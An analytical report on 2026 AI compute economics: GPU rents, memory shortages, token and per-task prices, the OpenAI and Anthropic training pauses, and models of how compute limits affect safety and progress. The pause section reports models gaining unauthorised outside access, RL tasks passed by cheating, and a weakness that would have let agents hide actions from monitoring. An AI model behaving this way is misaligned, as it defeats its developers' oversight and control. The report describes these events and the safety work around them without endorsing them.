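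The indices disagree about when rents began to rise. Between January and March, SemiAnalysis's one-year H100 price rose by about a third, while Ornn's H100 price fell to about 23 per cent below its January level and stayed fairly stable until May. Ornn mainly deals in short contracts, which could explain part of the difference. But SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips were sold out from February, which is hard to reconcile with a falling short-term price. When Ornn's H100 price recovered, it rose 63 per cent in one month, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

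Some of these companies also have an interest in the result. SemiAnalysis helps clients find chips to rent, Ornn brokers them, and a16z's crypto arm led an investment in Ornn in June. Prices for newer chips still clearly rose, since even the most cautious source shows an increase. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked posted on-demand prices at 75 providers from October 2024 to November 2026. The median for the newest generation rose from $2.12 to $5.45, probably in part because more powerful chips were added to the group. The median for the generation that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

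### Memory and the cost of buying chips

A shortage of memory made the shortage of chips worse. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on track to reach about four and five times their level a year earlier. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* later gave a less precise figure, a tenfold rise in a year for DRAM, the broader class that includes both. High-bandwidth memory, which only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron produce in quantity, was also scarce. Ornn (2026) noted in March that at least one of the three had already sold its entire output for the year at agreed prices.

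Higher memory prices indirectly raised the cost of renting chips. According to SemiAnalysis, server manufacturers raised their prices by much more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled orders for new servers because they expected too little profit from them, so fewer chips reached the rental market. Others saw rents rising and rushed to buy servers before they became even more expensive, which tightened supply further.

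Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists servers with eight Nvidia chips at asking prices that work out to about $68,000 per chip for the new B300, $40,600 for new H100s and $30,750 for refurbished H100s. It gives no earlier prices, so it doesn't show how much they had risen. Higher rents can support the price of an old chip by shortening the time it takes to earn back its purchase price. Before electricity and other costs, a refurbished H100 rented continuously would take about two years to do so at the October 2025 contract price of $1.70 an hour, and a year and a half at the March price of $2.35.

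### Rationing

In spring 2026 many customers could not rent chips at any price. SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, a small order, and half the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Some cloud companies stopped renting out single servers, and some renters sublet part of what they had.

The shortage fell hardest on companies without long contracts. AI laboratories typically rent large clusters for four or five years, and they renewed their older contracts as these ended, so those chips never came back on the market. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had first agreed two or three years earlier. A company that had signed early might hardly notice the shortage, while a startup that rented month to month could lose its compute altogether.

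AI companies also rationed their customers' usage. GitHub set new limits on its programming assistant Copilot in April, citing heavy use. Windsurf, another programming tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas. Anthropic changed its usage limits in March and temporarily doubled allowances during off-peak hours. OpenAI decided to close its video generator Sora, partly to free compute for programming and business products. Its finance chief said the company was shelving other projects for lack of compute.

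Customers also got less reliable service. In the 90 days to 8 April, Anthropic's Claude was available to outside software 98.95 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder. That means almost 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99 per cent that established cloud companies usually achieve. Some business customers left, including the software company Retool, although its founder said he preferred Anthropic's model.

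Statistics based on posted prices make the shortage look milder than it was because they do not reflect cuts to usage limits. If a company halves what a $20 subscription allows, a customer who used the full allowance now pays twice as much for each task, but the posted price is still $20.

### What happened to token prices

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is the most careful study of token prices. To compare two ways of measuring inflation, Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, many from archived web pages, and combined 4,605 benchmark results into one capability score per model.

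A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model from month to month. A hedonic index estimates what a given level of capability costs, whichever model provides it. If a developer releases a better model at the same price as its old one, the matched-model index records no change. The hedonic index records a fall, because the same money now buys more. Zhu estimates it with the regression

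$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

where $p_{et}$ is the posted price of model listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, and $\delta_t$ captures how prices in that month differ at equal capability. The difference between two months' values of $\delta$ is the change in the quality-adjusted price.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40 per cent a year on Zhu's main estimate, and 29 to 59 per cent on alternative ones. The average posted price rose slightly, so better new models account for the whole decline. Prices of existing models fell only 7 per cent a year.

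The quality-adjusted price also stopped falling after 2025. It more than halved between January and December of that year, then rose about 5 per cent from January to July 2026, with a margin of error from a 17 per cent fall to a 32 per cent rise. Had prices kept falling at their 2025 pace, they would have dropped about 40 per cent in those seven months. On this reading, the shortage did affect users, because they missed a price cut they would otherwise have had.

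The timing fits, but the evidence is weak because prices fall irregularly. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered Zhu's data. Seven months could pass without another such model even if there were no chip shortage. Zhu warns against basing a forecast on a rate from such a short and uneven period.

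On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that range, by 80 per cent, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Zhu's main result leaves out whatever followed that cut, because it stops in July, after which the prices come from a different source.

The Luna cut came three weeks after the model went on sale, while rents were still high. The newsletter suggests that customers had found alternatives. Since February, at least 30 per cent of the work American companies sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had gone to Chinese models. Prices went up at the top of the market, where there are fewer alternatives. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, double the price of Opus 5, and the price of Google's leading Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations, according to Tunguz (2026).

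a16z's *Charts of the Week* reports that the average price paid per million tokens fell from about 90 cents to 50 cents during 2026. This is consistent with Zhu's flat index, which weights every listing equally regardless of use. If customers move work from expensive models to cheaper ones, the average price they pay falls even when no model changes its price.

### The price of a finished task

Newer models use more tokens, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) priced whole benchmark runs in *The Price of Progress*. For the period from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

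The cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and almost twelvefold on competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, was also about fivefold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall. Most of these declines are much faster than Zhu's 40 per cent a year. Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including ones few customers have reason to buy.

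Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. Developers got higher scores partly by spending more on each run. The researchers estimated that GPQA scores would have improved about half as fast at a constant cost per run. In their main sample, a score of 50 per cent would typically become 79 per cent a year later, but only 66 per cent if the cost of a run stayed the same. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests. On GPQA it disappeared when the sample included only the seven models that set records, though that is too few to show much.

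In a shortage, this result means that users who cannot increase their spending still get better models, but on some kinds of task the improvement is slower than headline scores suggest.

A chip can cost more to rent while a given task gets cheaper, because developers keep finding ways to do the task in less chip time. Leaving aside changes in profit margins,

$$\text{price per task} = \text{rent per chip-hour} \times \text{chip-hours per task}$$

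Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and a task takes three minutes, so the task costs 10 cents. The rent then rises by 50 per cent to $3, while better software cuts the chip time by two thirds to one minute. The task now costs 5 cents, so the higher rent has cancelled only part of the saving from the software.

A cut of two thirds in a year is realistic. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the cost of the same performance to about a third each year, excluding savings from cheaper hardware, which they assume falls in cost by 30 per cent a year. If hardware costs had kept falling at that rate, the task in the example would have cost about 2.3 cents instead of 5, so the shortage would have roughly doubled its price.

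For a user whose tasks keep growing, longer chip time also raises the bill. If an agent needs nine minutes of chip time for a harder version of the task instead of three, the bill goes from 10 cents to 45. The extra time at the old rent accounts for 20 cents of the increase, and the higher rent accounts for the other 15.

Efficiency may also help explain why rents rose. A company with customers waiting will pay more to rent a chip that can answer three times as many questions in an hour. This could be why even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, costs more to rent than it did in January. SemiAnalysis argues that rents can go much higher before customers cut back, because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. That estimate draws heavily on the firm's own experience with the tools and probably doesn't hold for most buyers.

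We still don't know how the price of a finished task changed during the shortage. Gundlach and colleagues' data end in November 2025, just after rents began to rise. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, gave a result for the price per task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, made in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The resulting estimates range from a large fall in price to a large rise.

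### Whether prices rise faster than they fall

Petrol prices tend to rise faster after oil prices go up than they fall after oil prices go down. Robert Bacon named this pattern in *Rockets and feathers* (1991), a study of British petrol prices in the 1980s. Borenstein, Cameron and Gilbert confirmed it for the United States in *Do Gasoline Prices Respond Asymmetrically to Crude Oil Price Changes?* (1997). Sam Peltzman examined 77 consumer goods and 165 producer goods in *Prices Rise Faster than They Fall* (2000) and found the same pattern in more than two thirds of the markets.

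The usual test separates cost increases from cost decreases. In simplified form, with $p$ for the retail price and $c$ for the cost,

$$\Delta p_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n}\left(\beta_i^{+}\,\Delta c_{t-i}^{+} + \beta_i^{-}\,\Delta c_{t-i}^{-}\right) + e_t$$

Here $\Delta c^{+}$ is the change in cost in periods when cost rose and zero otherwise, and $\Delta c^{-}$ is the change in periods when cost fell and zero otherwise. Adding up the $\beta$ coefficients week by week shows how much of a cost increase or decrease sellers have passed on so far. If they pass on increases sooner than decreases, prices follow the pattern known as "rockets and feathers". The result can depend on the data. Bachmeier and Griffin (2003) found almost no asymmetry in daily American wholesale petrol prices.

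Economists still argue about the cause. Sellers may keep the old price after their costs fall until a competitor undercuts them. Customers may also compare prices less when prices are falling, which lets sellers keep the extra profit for longer. Either could happen in AI, which has few leading developers and where switching between models takes some work.

The one-year contract price of an H100 took about 17 months to fall from $2.35 to $1.70 and only five months to climb back. It fell slowly because supply grew gradually, and rose quickly because demand jumped. Sellers who adjusted equally fast in both directions would have produced the same curve, so it is not evidence of the "rockets and feathers" pattern in the petrol studies, which compare how sellers respond to equal rises and falls in cost.

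Posted token prices seem, if anything, to respond to costs in the opposite way to petrol prices. In Zhu's data, the prices of existing models drifted down in 2025, when rents were falling, but barely moved in 2026, when rents rose. Developers seem to avoid raising the price of a model already on sale. They can instead charge more for the next model or tighten usage limits, and a test that used only the posted prices of existing models would miss both.

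AI price data are not yet good enough to test properly whether prices respond differently to rises and falls in cost. The petrol studies used years of frequent observations with many rises and falls, while the H100 rental record contains little more than one long fall and one rise. H100 rents are also a poor measure of what compute costs the largest developers, which pay prices fixed years earlier. List prices for AI models leave out private discounts. Gundlach and colleagues removed price increases from their data because most occurred when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means their data can't be used to compare rises with falls.

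Better rent data may come from futures, which are contracts that set a price now for a chip-hour at a later date. CME Group, which runs commodity exchanges, planned to launch them on 5 October 2026 but postponed, and regulators had not yet approved them. Futures prices would also show what buyers and sellers expected before a shock, which researchers now have to reconstruct from old forecasts like Cast AI's.

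## The training pauses of 2026 and the division of compute between capability and safety

In the summer of 2026, while customers were waiting for chips, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training because models they were testing had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. Both companies wanted stronger safeguards before resuming. The pauses reduced the compute used for training, but the companies' stocks of chips kept growing. OpenAI's had been quadrupling every year, or growing by about 5 per cent every two weeks.

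### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Developers run RL in environments, sets of tasks with the simulated computers and tools a model needs to attempt them.

| Company | What it paused | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | two weeks, after a July incident |
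| OpenAI | its largest planned RL run | until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | several weeks; most RL had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | ended by 31 August |

OpenAI's first step was broader than the two-week pause. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the work on Astra, its next model, was still on hold in mid-August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training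 for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it restarted the large one, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

The September pause has also ended. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so using the announcement date as the end of the pause would triple its length.

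Anthropic's pause was narrower. In mid-August the company argued that its most capable models did not need a general pause as long as it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for better software to detect escape attempts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

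In these statements, neither company says how many chips were affected or how they were used instead. Some probably served customers, who wanted all the capacity they could get. Others may have sat idle, because a company that expects to restart a large run within days has little reason to reassign its chips.

### Why the capability record shows no dip

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was still rising in a straight line when OpenAI released Astra in September. The pauses could hardly have changed that, because this series tracks the best score so far from any developer and stays flat only until someone releases a better model. If OpenAI pauses and a rival releases a stronger model the same month, the series rises as usual.

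The expected effect is also small. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. If the company had made no progress in that time and never caught up, its models would score about one ECI point lower on any later date, well within the margin of error of a single score. One point corresponds to a METR time horizon about 13 per cent shorter.

Any loss would also appear only in later releases, because the larger runs that OpenAI held back were for future versions of Astra. The disappointing GPT-6.2 came out in November, after both pauses, but a loss of one index point would not explain its reception.

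Decisions about releases can affect the public record far more than short pauses in training. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases. The ECI doesn't include unreleased models, so it could show a slowdown at a laboratory whose internal models were improving as fast as ever. To measure the effect of a pause directly, a researcher would need the date and test scores of each version of a model that a company saves during training. Laboratories have these scores but seldom publish them.

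### Whether a laboratory can catch up

A laboratory keeps receiving chips during a pause, so it might resume with a much larger training run than its last one and quickly reach the level of capability it would have reached without the pause. People who debate AI policy call this potential for a jump an overhang. Some argue that it makes pauses dangerous, because fast progress afterwards would leave little time to study each new level of capability. A jump would shorten the period when safety researchers have strong models to work with, which is when they can use time best.

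AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay on limits to training compute, describes two extremes for what happens after a pause. In one, a laboratory returns to an underlying curve of possible progress once the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a laboratory that pauses for six months stays six months behind. The author expects the truth to lie in between but does not know where. It would help to know how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good, chips matter most and catching up is easy. If it would have been far worse, a laboratory also needs the methods researchers discovered in the meantime.

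Even if progress depends only on chips, the laboratory doesn't fully recover from a pause. It has more chips when it resumes, but the chip-hours it left unused are lost. Suppose a laboratory's compute quadruples each year and its progress depends on the total chip-hours it has put into training. If it pauses for the first six months of a year, it loses a third of that year's chip-hours rather than half, because it has fewer chips early in the year. It reaches its planned total for the year about two months late.

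The main reply to the catch-up argument is that other things a laboratory needs don't accumulate the way chips do. AI Impacts points out that a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, speed up research and generate data on how people use them. A laboratory that stops improving its models gets less of these benefits, and some of its researchers may leave.

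That reply applies better to a ban lasting years than to the pauses of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic kept serving customers, so revenue and feedback from use continued, and their researchers could still run small experiments. A few weeks is also too short for many people to change jobs.

Catching up also requires the restriction to end abruptly. OpenAI's pauses did, but the safeguards it introduced during them continue to take time and compute. OpenAI now argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used by the models it monitors. If all of OpenAI's work needed this monitoring, the company would get a sixth less work from its chips, and at its usual growth would need about seven weeks to make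 up the difference. This overstates the effect, because some of the work needs no such monitoring, but seven weeks is about twice as long as the two pauses combined. The lasting effect of the safeguards may therefore matter more than the pauses.

### Dividing compute between capability and safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how a laboratory divides its compute. The model covers the period between an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field, during which capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1.

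A laboratory has total compute $K$, which doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does. At full speed it gives 50 per cent to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. If $x$ is the share for capability research, capability grows at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

Here $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research. It rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. The square root means a laboratory has to quadruple its research compute to double its speed.

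At full speed the period lasts 18 months. For any other constant share $x$, in per cent, its length $T$ in months follows from

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{50}{x}}\left(2^{18/12} - 1\right)$$

Halving the research share to 25 per cent raises $T$ from 18 to 22.1 months. If the stock of chips stayed constant, $T$ would rise to about 25.5 months rather than double to 36, because of the square root. Growth in the stock shortens the time further, because a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips. Losing half the chips at the start would cause the same delay if the rest kept doubling, because only the product of $x$ and $K$ matters.

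Under the formula, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end by 4.1 months, while raising it to 75 per cent brings the end forward by only 2.2 months. These changes are equal in percentage points but not in proportion, since the cut halves research compute and the rise increases it by only half. The effects are nearly equal when the changes are proportional. Dividing the share by 1.5 delays the end by 2.3 months, and multiplying it by 1.5 brings the end forward by 2.2.

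Safety research builds up knowledge, $S$, which reduces the danger at every later stage. The hazard $\lambda$ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, occurs:

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

The $h$ term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. The $k$ term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. A year of safety research at the 5 per cent share multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Slowing down gives safety knowledge time to build up, but it also keeps a dangerous model in use for longer. If safety researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only add to the risk.

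Gan's inputs are assumptions, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the square root, the growth of compute and the 5 per cent safety share. The delay depends less on the square root than on the assumption that chips keep doubling every six months. If speed were proportional to research compute, halving the share would make the period 23.4 months instead of 22.1. The doubling rate matches OpenAI's recent growth, but the company may not be able to sustain it.

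Gan developed the model to study competition, which makes it relevant to the pauses because each company made its own decision to pause. In the model, if one of three racing laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 per cent.

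### What safety work received in 2026

OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements about the pauses give no figure for the share of compute used for safety before, during or after a pause, so nobody can use them to test Gan's 5 per cent or to find out whether safety's share rises or falls when chips are short. They do contain scattered evidence about particular decisions.

OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems before other paused research. The 20 per cent for monitoring is compute used to watch current models, and only partly to learn how to make later ones safer. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the company's projected spending on R&D compute in 2025.

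Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards and security, and stopped developing most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The effort began in April, months before the pauses, while Anthropic was limiting customers' usage because it had too little compute. The shortage evidently didn't prevent the effort, but Anthropic moved people rather than chips, and its stated reason was that its models and its use of agents were creating risks faster than its defences improved.

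Rapid expansion also strained safety work. In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them for flaws, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Software flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each case. The company froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use, which it reinstated only after fixing them. More chips would not have helped much, because the company was short of reviewers. A company that doubles its training compute may need to hire and train more reviewers before its safety checks catch up.

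The pauses delayed some safety work as well as training. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests, which are a safety measure, until testers agreed to stricter precautions. It later added pre-release tests, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model breaks the rules when it cannot succeed honestly. Anthropic admits that its earlier testing had not revealed how serious the problem was.

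OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found more weaknesses. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI reported fixing all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

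### A pause compared with a budget cut

A pause in training can free chips and staff for safety work, while a budget cut can take them away from both capability and safety. A pause does not guarantee more safety work, since a company can use all the freed chips to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by the same economist, treats a pause with that outcome as a separate kind.

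The table below applies Gan's equations and inputs to one-year shocks that begin at the start of the 18-month period. The figures are not Gan's own results. In the three pauses, capability research stops but chips keep arriving. In the two budget cuts, the laboratory gets no new chips but keeps half its compute on capability research.

| Shock | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% |
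| Pause, safety share raised to 20% | 5 months | 36% |
| Pause, safety share stays at 5% | 5 months | 52% |
| Pause, all compute goes to customers | 5 months | 70% |
| Budget cut, safety share stays at 5% | 7 months | 63% |
| Budget cut, safety gets no compute for the year | 7 months | 80% |

The percentages depend on an assumed 75 per cent at full speed, so only the differences between rows matter. A year without new chips delays the end more than a year without capability research does. After the pause, the laboratory has four times as many chips as when it stopped, whereas after the budget cut it has the same number as a year earlier. The budget cut also leaves it a year behind its planned stock from then on.

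In this model, a budget cut that also takes compute away from safety research makes catastrophe more likely than no cut would, even though progress is slower. Slower progress reduces risk in the model only because safety researchers use the extra time to learn. Half of their learning needs no dedicated compute, so the pause that gives all the compute to customers still reduces risk slightly.

Gan's model probably understates the harm from a budget cut, because it assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute given to safety, not the number of chips. In the model, a laboratory that kept giving safety 5 per cent of a smaller stock of chips would learn as much about safety as before. This is hard to believe of research that involves training and testing large models, and Gan lists it as a limitation. The model also leaves out staff, but a company short of money can dismiss safety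 researchers as well as buy fewer chips.

It is unknown whether a developer short of money would cut safety first. The market sell-offs of 2025 and 2026 provide no example, because the largest companies barely changed their plans. Managers might protect products that bring in revenue and cut research with no immediate return, which would include much safety research. But they might find security and monitoring hard to cut, because these now determine whether OpenAI can train and release its models. Long-term safety research would then be more likely to be cut than monitoring, and a single total for safety spending would not show the difference.

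## A forecast of slower compute growth: Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model

Gan assumes that a laboratory's chips keep doubling every six months. Longer lead times or reluctant lenders could end that growth within a few years, so forecasters need a way to estimate how much progress would slow if compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues proposed one in November 2025. In their model, the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of R&D compute. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they found that AI systems able to do month-long software tasks could arrive years later than if the past trend continued.

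### How the model links compute to time horizon

The model starts from two observations. METR's time horizon grew exponentially at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, and R&D compute also grew exponentially at a constant rate. To check the second, the researchers estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They had to guess which chips the company used and how fully it used them. OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same exponential rate.

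The model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Y$ | time horizon at 50 per cent success, in minutes |
| $C$ | training compute, in FLOP |
| $E$ | compute used for experiments, in FLOP |
| $A$ | algorithmic multiplier, so that $AC$ is effective compute |
| $\gamma$ | elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute |
| $\lambda$ | how strongly experiment compute speeds up algorithmic progress |
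| $\beta$ | how quickly new ideas become harder to find |

A $g$ with a subscript is the growth rate of that quantity, measured as the yearly change in its logarithm.

The first assumption is that time horizon depends only on effective compute, so $Y = F(AC)$ for some function $F$. Effective compute grows when either training compute or algorithms improve, and therefore

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

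The second assumption concerns where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. More experiments raise it. Past discoveries lower it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. This growth rate itself rises or falls at the rate $\lambda g_E - \beta g_A$. If experiments grow quickly compared with algorithms, algorithmic progress speeds up, and in the opposite case it slows down. It settles where the two terms cancel:

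$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes a matter of months. It would take slightly longer after a slowdown, so algorithms would keep improving at close to their old pace for a while after the growth of experiments slowed.

The last step assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, $g_R$, which gives the main result:

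$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R$$

If the coefficient on $g_R$ is constant, the growth rate of the time horizon eventually becomes proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the horizon. $\gamma$ is constant only if $F$ is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues infer the power law from the constant past growth of both series, and their forecast requires it to keep holding.

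The model's equation for algorithms includes compute but not researchers, human or artificial. It therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms without more hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that this assumption is contestable, but chose it partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple.

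### What the tests support

The two past trends cannot show that compute caused the growth in time horizons, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates have growth rates in a constant ratio. OpenAI's staff also grew, by about 1.6-fold a year, and a model with staff as the only cause could fit the trend in time horizons just as well. The causal claim therefore comes from the assumptions. The symmetry between slower and faster growth is also an assumption, because the data include no long slowdown in OpenAI's R&D compute growth.

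Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a separate test. Developers often release several sizes of a model trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within such a family $A$ is fixed, so the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the slope should be the same in every family.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted one slope to all the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels.

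The points flatten somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so its largest model had less text per parameter than was ideal. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training result. This raised the R² to 0.949 and gave a slope, $\gamma$, of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8.

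This is decent evidence for a power law over the range they tested, though it comes from only two families of models, and some flattening may remain. It can't test the other half of the paper's model, in which experiments improve the algorithms, because it compares models with identical algorithms. An estimate the paper cites for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95, which means that almost half of the growth in time horizons comes from those improvements.

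The model also implies a rate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in time horizons that training compute doesn't explain must come from algorithms. The estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, close to earlier ones, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is only weak support.

### Month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They then calculated the future growth of the time horizon by multiplying future compute growth by the past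 ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability | 7 years |

Later milestones slip more because developers have to cover more of the distance to them at the slower pace. Suppose a slowdown begins at time $s$ and leaves a fraction $m$ of the old growth rate. A milestone that was due at a later time $T$ then slips by

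$$\text{delay} = (T - s)\left(\frac{1}{m} - 1\right)$$

If growth halves at the start of 2028, milestones due before then aren't delayed, one due at the start of 2029 is delayed by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 is delayed by four.

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect. The tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time are shorter than those it can complete half the time, so on any trend, models reach month-long tasks at 80 per cent reliability later than at 50 per cent. The essay *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the gap at around a year if progress continues at its long-run pace. Most of that year's worth of progress would come after compute growth slows, so it would take several years.

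Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. Algorithmic progress then depends on both experiment compute and the number of researchers, with about two thirds of the weight on researchers. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Staff growth would probably slow too, because the same investors pay for both staff and compute, and that would bring the figure back towards 50.

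The forecast changes much more if it accounts for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a concave curve, on which each further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by a smaller factor. It fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. On this curve, AI reaches one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability seven years late instead of two, because it needs more compute and more of that compute has to come after 2028. The main forecast understates the delay if returns to compute are diminishing and overstates it if they are increasing.

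The paper may understate the importance of its assumption that training and experiments take fixed shares of R&D compute. Suppose a developer's R&D compute slows from fourfold to twofold growth a year, but it keeps training compute growing fourfold, starting from a tenth of the total. If algorithms adjust immediately, the paper's equations imply that growth in the time horizon is under 30 per cent below its previous rate in the first year and about a third below in the second. With fixed shares, it would be half the previous rate. In the third year experiments have to shrink, and growth is more than 60 per cent below its previous rate. Someone watching only the first two years would underestimate the eventual slowdown.

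### Equal changes in growth, unequal changes in dates

The model treats faster and slower compute growth alike, but they do not move forecast dates by equal amounts. For example, going from a time horizon of 4 hours, a little above GPT-5's, to one of 167 hours, roughly one month of full-time work, takes 5.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about 38 months.

| Growth rate of time horizon | Months to reach 167 hours | Change in date | Time horizon after 38 months |
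|---|---|---|---|
| Half the trend | 75 | 38 months later | 26 hours |
| On trend | 38 | – | 167 hours |
| 1.5 times the trend | 25 | 13 months earlier | about 1,080 hours |
| Twice the trend | 19 | 19 months earlier | about 7,000 hours |

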